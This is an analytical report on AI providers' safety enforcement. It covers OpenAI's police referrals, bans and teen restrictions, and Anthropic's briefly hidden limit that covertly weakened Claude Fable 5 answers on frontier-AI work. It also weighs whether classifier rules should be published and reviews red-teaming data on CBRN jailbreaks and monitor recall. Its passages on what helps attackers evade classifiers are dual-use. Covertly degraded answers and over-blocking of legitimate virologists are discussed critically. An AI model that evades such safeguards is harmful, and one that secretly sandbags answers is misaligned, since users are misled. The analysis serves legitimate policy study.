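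OpenAI's published standard for referring cases to law enforcement has changed. In the August 2025 wording that Al-Sibai quotes, OpenAI "may" refer a case that involves "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026 the company wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The newer text is firmer about what OpenAI will do and no longer requires the harm to be serious or physical, but it adds that the risk must be credible. The new wording appears to cover more cases, especially since OpenAI also calls its criteria flexible, but it doesn't show how much practice changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Without the number of cases that staff considered, this figure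 is weak evidence of the standard they applied.

The April document also doesn't say which police force OpenAI contacts when it is unsure where a user lives, how much of the conversation it sends, how quickly it acts or whether it tells the user about the referral.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said that its policies for users under 18 could involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress. OpenAI may therefore respond differently to two users who write the same thing about themselves if its systems estimate that only one of them is under 18.

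Most enforcement cases go no further than a ban. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately when it finds a bannable offence, and that it tries to detect and stop new accounts by the same person. These measures can fail. Harrison Dupré reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a new account after OpenAI deactivated the first.

Banned users can appeal. An OpenAI help page tells them to use the link in the notification email, or a web form if they can't open the email, and to include their account details and any relevant context. Context is hard to supply without knowing which conversation caused the ban, and the notice may not identify it. In late 2026, for example, OpenAI deactivated the account of the television network Real America's Voice under its election rules. RedState's *So It Begins* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, quotes OpenAI's email to the network, which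 named "Election Interference" as the violation but didn't identify the activity. The network said that it had used ChatGPT for script research, graphics and coding. OpenAI later restored the account, called the deactivation a mistake and apologised, but did not explain what had triggered it.

Users whose prompts are blocked get even less information. OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked* refers them to the general usage policies and to customer support.

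### The changes announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced stricter rules on violence for all users and further limits for teenagers. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists the announcement as "Community safety report and new protections for teens". The most detailed summary is *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a little-known website. Its main points match those in Constantin and in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

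| Change | Users affected | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out | Everyone | Rollout to begin within weeks |
| More cautious answers after warning signs in recent chats | Everyone | Rollout to begin within weeks |
| Less practical information about weapons and security systems, even without warning signs | Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 | Rollout to begin within weeks |
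| Automatic end to chats that fixate on violence, with a possible pause of the account after several | Everyone | Rollout to begin within weeks |
| Alert to parents when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence | Linked family accounts | In effect since July 2026 |
| Alert to parents when OpenAI pauses a teenager's account over violence | Linked family accounts | In development |

The rule on past attacks applies regardless of the user's intent. ChatGPT is not supposed to reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how they obtained them, even if the information is available elsewhere online. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes OpenAI's concern that detailed comparisons of the scale of harm "could amplify an attacker's notoriety". People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning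 signs.

OpenAI says that these limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. Historians and reporters therefore can't get some answers they have a legitimate use for, but OpenAI doesn't have to distinguish them from admirers of past attacks. Outsiders can also test the rule more easily, since two accounts that ask the same question about a past attack should face the same limits.

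The rule for ending chats is much less predictable. OpenAI has not defined "fixating" on violence or the warning signs that lead to more cautious answers, and it says it is still working on how to recognise such signs reliably. Because ChatGPT can end a chat automatically, a classifier's mistake could interrupt a conversation before any reviewer has seen it. This would be an annoyance for a novelist, but it could cut off the help that OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to give someone who is angry and wants to be talked out of violence.

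For teenagers, the outcome also depends on a prediction of their age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users go into the teen version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. In 2025 the company said it would choose the under-18 version whenever it was unsure. Some adults will therefore get the stricter weapons rules by mistake, although they can prove their age through Persona, a verification company. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens. If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager gets the looser rules.

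The alerts to parents were already operating before the October announcement. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported their introduction in July. They reach only families that have linked their accounts, which requires the teenager's permission. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* points out that teenagers have little incentive to agree. CNA cites a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI sends an alert about violence after it deactivates an account, so parents may hear nothing while the company is still deciding what to do.

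It is unclear how many of the other changes have taken effect. OpenAI's newsroom page listed no further announcement on violence up to 9 November. An OpenAI help page on account warnings mentions "conversation endings and suspensions related to violence" but gives no start date for them, so it may describe an earlier measure.

OpenAI has given more detail about a similar measure for requests for child abuse material. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that ChatGPT ends the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from the user's history. If OpenAI suspends the account, it emails the user the reason, the length of the suspension and any next steps, and the user can appeal. The measure covers personal accounts on the web and in mobile apps but not business or education workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps. If OpenAI limits the violence rule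 in the same way, ChatGPT could end a conversation in a personal account but allow the same one in a work account.

### Other providers

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that banned users can still log in to export their data, which might help them appeal by letting them find the conversation that caused the ban. But Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, and the page doesn't say which violations lead to restrictions.

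The companies also differ in how they treat minors. Semafor reports that Anthropic requires users to enter a date of birth showing they are over 18, so it has less need for separate rules for teenagers, at least in theory. Meta, like OpenAI, alerts parents, but the alerts Semafor describes are for conversations about self-harm.

This evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI discloses more than OpenAI about how staff review violent conversations and when they contact the police, because it doesn't include a comparison of the companies' own policies on violence.

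## Why the criteria are not published

Anthropic says it withholds parts of its criteria for security reasons. It argues that attackers can learn from what they see of a safeguard, and that describing specific CBRN threats could encourage attempts. Companies might also keep criteria private because the rules change quickly, or because disclosure could expose them to lawsuits and help competitors, but they seldom give these reasons. Security is a good reason to withhold training examples and the most detailed CBRN rules, but a weak reason to withhold error rates or most of the rules on violence.

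### Helping people evade the rules

Anthropic made the evasion argument most directly in June 2026, when it explained why it had hidden a safeguard in Claude Fable 5. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be made robust, which takes time. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, compares a visible flag to an oracle that anyone can ask what the classifier catches. To compensate, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

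This argument is about visible decisions, but the criteria are written rules. Claude's CBRN fallbacks are already visible, so a patient attacker can learn a little about the boundary from each one. Publishing the rules would save that attacker some time, but how much depends on how detailed they are. Anyone planning to misuse Fable 5 would already expect it to block virology, so publishing that rule would help them little. A list of exempt uses would help them more, because it would show which legitimate purposes to claim. Anthropic wrote such exemptions into its biology constitution in August 2026, which probably made the text more useful both to scientists and to people posing as them.

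Publishing a threshold, such as blocking everything that scores above 0.7, would tell an attacker who can't see the scores almost nothing. Live scores would reveal much more, because they show how close each attempt came to the threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) shows that the moderation endpoint returns live scores, but they don't come from ChatGPT's own CBRN monitor.

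For violence, a published rule could teach a dangerous user which details to leave out. If OpenAI said it contacted the police only when someone named a target and a date, a careful attacker would name neither. But OpenAI has already said that it considers targets, means and timing, and that it may act without them. Publishing more detail about how reviewers weigh these signs would help an attacker somewhat, but publishing how many cases they review or how often they disagree would not.

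### Rules that reveal what is dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. CBRN rules can create this risk. To settle difficult cases in biology, a rule may have to name the agents, techniques or stages of work that the provider considers most dangerous. A reader without expertise could use the rule as a list of places to start. Anthropic withheld the specifics of the threats in its 2025 safeguards report, citing the fear of encouraging attempts. Publishing OpenAI's map of the steps an attacker can't skip would carry a similar risk.

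Some of this information is already public. Governments publish lists of controlled pathogens and chemicals, so publishing a rule that only referred to those lists would reveal little. The provider's own judgement of where a chatbot would help an attacker most is more sensitive, because it comes from tests and expert advice that few attackers could obtain.

This is the best reason for withholding detailed biological and chemical rules. It is an even stronger reason to withhold labelled examples, which may contain the dangerous answers themselves. It doesn't apply to a classifier's error rates or to what happens after a message is flagged, since neither contains technical information.

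The argument that publishing the criteria would spread dangerous knowledge also hardly applies to violence. Publishing what counts as "fixating" on violence, or how many such chats lead to a pause, would not teach anyone how to carry out an attack. OpenAI would have to justify keeping either private by arguing that publication would help people evade detection.

### Rules that change quickly

OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner, its internal model for applying written policies, lets it change a safety policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some recent launches, this kind of safety checking used up to 16% of the total computation. OpenAI presents the speed as an advantage and doesn't give it here as a reason for secrecy.

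It would be a poor reason anyway, because companies already publish records of changes to other documents. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 dates each set of revisions and includes changes as minor as a switch to American spelling. Anthropic could keep a similar record for its classifier rules, with sensitive passages removed.

A provider could also publish rules after replacing them. An old version would be less useful to an attacker, but a user whose account was suspended in March could still check the rule that applied then. Such a record is more useful when rules change often, because people can't otherwise tell whether a new block comes from a new rule or a mistake.

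### Commercial and legal costs

Detailed rules and good training data take expert work, and a competitor could copy them. This may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI keep them private, although Anthropic has published its training method and half of a research constitution. Neither company gives copying as a reason in the statements discussed above.

Publishing error rates can also make a company look worse than competitors that publish nothing. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that makers of classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) did not want to be the first to publish evidence that their classifiers work, despite calls for it. Platforms depend on a very small number of these opaque classifiers to find new images.

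Legal risk is a plausible reason for not publishing exact criteria, but it is hard to document. If OpenAI published an exact standard for contacting the police, a victim's family could argue in court that the company had failed to meet it. A flexible standard makes that argument harder. OpenAI's stated reason for flexibility is that dangerous users don't always reveal a specific plan. Both reasons may have played a part, and the published wording doesn't show which mattered more.

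### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied on the evasion argument to hide a safeguard from users of Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, notes that the launch post named three areas in which another model would take over: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic promised in the post to tell users whenever this happened.

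The 319-page system card described a fourth area, which the launch post left out. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user, through methods such as altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

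The hidden limit did not concern CBRN. Fallbacks for biology and chemistry were visible from the start, and some critics of the hidden limit accepted them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but says Anthropic was entitled to use them.

Anthropic said it imposed the limit because Fable could speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks without comparable safeguards. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that technical enforcement would also apply to people who ignored the terms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the consumer terms are broad enough to cover almost any AI research.

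Critics suspected other motives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. According to the LessWrong commentary, Anthropic was probably motivated by both safety and competition, and both motives were legitimate.

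These suspicions explain why Anthropic might want to restrict AI development, but not why it hid the restriction. A company that wants to hold back competitors can do so openly, as Anthropic did after it changed course. Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because hidden ones could target requests more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about a day of the backlash. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as biology requests did, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The revised system card still describes the target as narrow but neither repeats nor replaces the 0.03% estimate, so outsiders can't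 tell how many more requests the visible version flags.

The LessWrong commentary argues that a visible classifier would have been better even with more false positives. Suppose that the visible classifier flags 0.3% of requests, ten times as many as the hidden one, and that the hidden limit makes users doubt the answers to 3% of requests. The hidden limit would then affect ten times as many requests as the visible classifier, even though Anthropic would weaken only one in a hundred of the doubted answers. Nobody has measured the 3%, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with AI safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limit and hesitated to use Fable at all.

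A reader of that essay later reported being visibly switched to a weaker model while using Fable to check possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The weaker model's work was so good that the reader would have missed the switch without the notice. This false positive did little damage, but it shows that a user might never discover one if the switch were hidden.

According to the essay, if hidden safeguards are harder to evade, Anthropic should have had more reason to hide those for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to biology. Anthropic may have kept these safeguards visible because a deliberately weakened answer can itself be dangerous. A doctor who asks about a poisoning needs to know when the system has fallen back to a weaker model, so that they can look elsewhere or treat the answer with more caution.

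Anthropic used visible safeguards for biology even though it believed that visibility made them easier to evade. One downside of this choice was probably the very broad block on biology at launch.

### How far a principle from cryptography applies

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak and are slow to replace, while a key is easy to change. Critics of secret safeguards often argue similarly. One person who replied to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* called the hidden limit "security by obscurity" and predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with.

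Someone who knows the design of a good cipher still has to find the key, and there are too many possible keys to try them all. A learned classifier offers no comparable guarantee. It will make mistakes on some inputs, and an attacker with a complete copy can search for them privately, without risking a ban. A provider can therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing the classifier itself.

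It does suggest that providers should expect attackers to learn the written rules, test whether the safeguards still work when they do, and prefer defences that don't depend on secret rules. Anthropic already has some of these defences, including retraining after an attack and the charge for blocked biology requests. A single leak or a patient group of attackers could defeat safeguards that work only while the rules are secret.

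Experience with security software also favours openness. François and colleagues quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which found a general consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers often obtain the tools anyway. This argument is weaker for CBRN rules, because a software maker can usually repair a published flaw, but nobody can withdraw knowledge about how to make a weapon.

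### Following and contesting the rules

People can't follow a rule they don't know, and they can't show that a provider has misapplied it. The LessWrong commentary makes this argument and says that people need to see the rules that apply to them, including rules they dislike, even though it takes the risk of evasion seriously.

People often need little detail about a rule to follow it. A virologist who knows that Fable 5 sends virology requests to Opus, for example, can plan around it. To contest a block, the virologist needs to know that it occurred and which category it fell under, and a notice can provide both without revealing anything dangerous. Showing that the block was a mistake also requires knowing whether the rules exempt this kind of work. A provider could publish clear exemptions for clinical care and teaching while withholding the finer distinctions closest to weapons work.

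Users' complaints also help the provider. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits them with much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers. When a safeguard is hidden, users can't report its false positives, and the provider can widen it without anyone outside noticing. Visible CBRN fallbacks let users report false positives. Users can also see when fallbacks become more frequent, but they can't tell whether the rules, the threshold or the model has changed.

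### The model card for child abuse images

A provider can also publish its categories and error rates while withholding examples and thresholds. OpenAI did much of this in November 2026 for its new classifier of child abuse images. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on definitions, the composition of the data, performance across demographic groups, tests on real traffic, the choice of the final version and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues say that such publications are rare in child safety and that people now have the information to use such a system as effectively as possible.

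One published figure estimates how often the classifier is right. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags on production images as new abuse material. The other 28% may include known abuse images as well as false alarms.

A platform can use the 72% figure to estimate how many reviewers it needs, and the figure is of almost no help to someone trying to evade the classifier. It doesn't show how many abusive images the classifier misses. OpenAI says the classifier finds roughly as many as the existing system, so if that system misses half, the new one misses about half too.

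OpenAI controls who can use its child safety image classifier. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, vetted organisations can use it for free and receive risk scores, which help them decide what to review first. The public can read about its performance but can't submit images and study the scores.

OpenAI has also published much of its policy on this material and the consequences of breaking it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company bans anyone who tries to generate or upload such material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. Business Standard describes a milder response in ChatGPT, a 24-hour pause, with longer restrictions or account closure for repeated violations. The pause probably applies to less serious conduct,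 such as searching for the material. Even so, it isn't obvious which consequence a particular user would face.

### Open classifiers and published categories

Some classifiers are open enough for anyone to run. Meta's Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, comes with a list of hazard categories adapted from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The categories include violent crimes and "indiscriminate weapons", which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. MLCommons publishes its categories but keeps the prompts for its official safety test secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

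OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy a developer gives it instead of a fixed list. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI developed it from Safety Reasoner. The open release therefore shows roughly how OpenAI applies a policy, but it doesn't include the policies OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

| Layer | OpenAI's child abuse image classifier | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-safeguard | MLCommons taxonomy |
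|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Public | Set by each developer | Set by each developer | Not applicable |
| Detailed rules | Definitions in the model card | Public category definitions | Written by each developer | Public category definitions |
| Labelled examples | Section on the composition of the data, but no images | Training data not public | Training data not public | Official test prompts secret |
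| Threshold | Vetted users receive scores | Set by each developer | No numerical threshold needed | Not applicable |
| Consequence | Partly public for ChatGPT | Set by each developer | Set by each developer | Not applicable |

A category such as "indiscriminate weapons" is safe to publish because it names broad classes of weapons without explaining how to make them, but it is nearly as vague as a usage policy. OpenAI's three categories of biological content are more informative, and the company evidently considered them safe to publish. Other providers could publish similarly detailed definitions for biology and chemistry.

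Publishing the classifier itself would be riskier. Researchers could examine Llama Guard's mistakes on their own computers, but so could attackers, and if a provider relied on the same model to block CBRN content, attackers could practise evading it on their own copy. But researchers need more than yes-or-no answers. François and colleagues point out that some standard measures of a classifier's accuracy require its scores, which many closed services withhold. A provider could give CBRN scores to vetted researchers, as OpenAI gives image scores to vetted organisations.

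Error rates are the easiest part of the child-safety model card to reproduce for CBRN classifiers. OpenAI has already published figures for the first stage of its biology monitor, but that stage only recognises a topic. The decision to withhold an answer depends on whether it would help someone make a weapon, and experts may disagree about this more often than reviewers disagree about whether an image is abusive. A provider would therefore need to publish both the error rates and how often its experts agreed.

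Recall is riskier to publish than precision. If a provider announced that its classifier caught 95% of dangerous biology requests but only 60% of dangerous chemistry requests, attackers would know to try chemistry. The provider could instead publish precision for each subject and recall only for CBRN as a whole. Toxicologists would then know what share of the blocks in their field were mistakes, and attackers still would not know which dangerous requests the classifier misses.

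## What the developers' own tests show

Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests in which their CBRN safeguards stopped most attacks. People paid by Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking its classifiers and rarely got answers to most of the questions it set. OpenAI measured how much prohibited biology content its monitor catches. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers counted as harmful, and Anthropic's largest tests used different classifiers from the ones it deployed. Both companies also define errors by their own rules, so a classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still block most of what a virologist asks.

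### Anthropic's first tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes tests of two systems, and some of its best-known figures come from each. The first test was red-teaming, in which people attack a safeguard to help its developer find weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that organises paid security tests, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about CBRN weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all of them. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got answered.

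A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details that a model without safeguards typically gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. The grading was imprecise because a long answer could score points without being much use to an attacker.

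The paper's figure of "over 3,000" hours is conservative. The researchers estimated about 4,700 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. However, the system that people attacked during those hours refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

For the second test, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers on rules about chemical weapons and adjusted them to refuse much less. With these classifiers, Claude blocked over 95% of 5,681 attack attempts, compared with 14% without them. Software assembled the attempts, using techniques that Anthropic had left out of the training data. The classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. Red-teamers didn't attack this version, so the 0.38-point increase doesn't apply to the system they tested for 3,000 hours.

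The 0.38% figure represents about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A similarly improved classifier with the broader CBRN rules wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the 0.38% was low partly because the rules behind it were narrower.

The paper also tested how much each layer of protection contributed, using a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no training to refuse and 14% of the time against ordinary Claude. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Claude's training to refuse therefore did little to stop people who were trying to get round the safeguards, and most of the reduction came from the classifiers.

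### The evidence for Claude Opus 4's safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it argued that the model's safeguards met the company's AI Safety Level 3 standard, which requires safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic both wrote this standard and judged whether the safeguards met it. In its safeguards report, the company interprets the requirement as placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon, and says that a precise numerical target is difficult to set.

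The report's largest human test was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. So universal jailbreaks existed for this system, but finding one took skill and persistence.

Anthropic warns that it did not deploy the classifiers used in the challenge. The deployed ones were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be easier to get past. They also covered a different subject, initially only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's report on activating the new protections.

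The safeguards report also argues that successful jailbreaks made Claude's answers worse. Across the eight questions, the passing answers scored 38.7 points, about 69% of the unguarded model's 55.95. Participants usually moved on once an answer passed, so they might have obtained more detail by continuing. On one question they averaged slightly more than the unguarded model (4.8 against 4.4), although the report describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher.

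Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a jailbreak would help a beginner. The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. Anthropic divided them into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, whose results were similar.

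This suggests the jailbreak made the answers much less useful. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions that others may not degrade the model's answers as much.

In Anthropic's automated tests, the biology classifiers it was preparing to release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attack attempts based on 25 harmful questions. A biology expert wrote the questions to resemble what Anthropic expected an attacker to ask. The test covers many ways of disguising a question but only 25 questions, so it provides little evidence about how the classifiers handle dangerous topics the expert didn't think of. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of attacks saved from earlier red-teaming, compared with 93.1% for a previous system.

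Another experiment tested Anthropic's method of retraining a classifier on synthetic variations of known jailbreaks. After the researchers retrained one on older attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the share of graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic concluded from this evidence that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available at most one day in every five to ten. This is a forecast, not a measured result, and it depends on how quickly the company would notice a new jailbreak and repair the classifiers.

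### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares Anthropic's new version of the 2025 design with three later systems. It measures security by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that got at least six of eight CBRN questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
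|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in the amount of computation required. The final system needs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier, which needed the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the 2025 design.

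The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper, but its own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so false positives make up less than 0.05% of all traffic, but the paper doesn't say how much less.

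It is also uncertain whether the final system is more secure than the two before it. If it were exactly as easy to get past as the two-stage system, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 serious ways past it on average, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were as weak as the 2025 design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates rest on the simplifying assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The results suggest that Anthropic cut the cost without making the system much easier to get past, but one vulnerability is too little evidence to rank the last three systems.

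The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading checklists. Better-prepared testers should find more weaknesses, so the later systems may be stronger than the table suggests. But it may also have been harder to get the systems to answer the new questions.

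The paper's main security claim is that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak for the final system. In this claim, a universal jailbreak is a method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Elsewhere the paper defines it as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field. The one high-risk vulnerability could meet that second definition, since it worked on at least six of the eight questions.

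Even under the stricter definition, a search that finds nothing only limits how common such methods are likely to be. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if an event doesn't occur in N independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N (with 95% confidence). Treating each of the 1,736 hours as a trial gives

- 3 ÷ 1,736 = about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours

Ten people as skilled as the testers, each working 20 hours a week, would reach 580 hours in about three weeks, and the test can't rule out that such a group would succeed.

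Participants in Anthropic's paid programme made 569,000 attempts to jailbreak the two-stage system without finding a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Red-teaming can also make a system look weaker than it would be in real use. Testers can continue after many blocked attempts, while a real attacker risks losing the account. In the first study, Anthropic told participants which of their answers had passed, which an attacker without scientific training often could not determine. A patient attacker with expert help might have neither disadvantage.

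### OpenAI's recall figures

In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gives recall and precision for both stages of its biology monitor.

| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology among other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Weaponisation or high-risk dual-use content among other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two recall figures come from tests too different to combine, so their product, about 80%, is not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous content the whole monitor catches. The 96.0% on the topic classifier's sample of realistic traffic measures agreement with automatically generated labels, some of which may be wrong.

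The reasoning model's harder test included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology, so the 83.8% figure might understate how much the model catches in practice. It might also overstate it, because OpenAI knew about the earlier failures and could have corrected them, but would not have seen a new attack before. Precision is even harder to apply to real use, where dangerous requests probably make up a much smaller share of the total than in the test.

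OpenAI separately tested how often the chatbot's training alone led it to answer safely. It did so on 87.9% of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, leaving the monitor to catch unsafe answers to the other 12.1%. If the monitor missed 16.2% of those, about 2% of all the prompts would get an unsafe answer. The real share could be higher, because a prompt that gets an unsafe answer from the chatbot may also be more likely to get past the monitor.

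Sixteen such specialists also attacked early versions of the complete product. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that in each of those 16 cases it either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many it fixed. In 25 other submissions, the specialists reported that the product was too cautious about safe biology.

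OpenAI also had people without a background in biology take quizzes on two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large benefit and found none. A smaller benefit is still possible, particularly on the first quiz.

OpenAI sent the red-teamers' conversations through its normal enforcement process for two days. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned all their accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI can catch people who attack the system persistently, but weaker evidence that it can catch someone who asks one suspicious question a week.

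OpenAI did not retest the monitor for GPT-5. The model's system card repeats the earlier figures, although the monitor now had to judge a different model's answers. The card also reports new red-teaming, in which nineteen people with doctorates in biological fields spent about 380 hours on the version for developers and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and says its monitor would have blocked all three.

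On Gray Swan, a platform where people compete to get past AI safeguards, participants made 28,367 attempts to get answers about biological weapons from GPT-5, and 277 (0.98%) succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 and the other two were grading errors. This suggests that the monitor catches many of the chatbot's failures, but OpenAI chose the 60 examples and judged the results itself.

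These figures describe the safeguards of summer 2025. The main tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card don't update them because those tests exclude the surrounding safeguards. Anthropic's 85% reduction in biology fallbacks for Fable 5 shows how much less the revised classifier blocks, but not its recall, the share of dangerous content it catches.

### Errors depend on where the provider draws the line

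Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on "out-of-scope content", so it can change the false-positive rate by redefining what is in scope, even if the classifier still blocks the same requests.

In an invented example, a virologist with an innocent project sends 200 requests in a month, 150 about virology and 50 about emails and budgets. The classifier blocks the 150 virology requests and allows the other 50. The table compares how two rules would score this result.

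| | Rule covers all virology | Rule covers only help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the rule allows | 50 | 200 |
| Allowed requests that the classifier blocks | 0 | 150 |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 75% |
| Requests the virologist gets answered | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 |

The classifier is perfect when judged by the broad rule and terrible when judged by the narrow one, but the virologist gets the same poor service in both cases.

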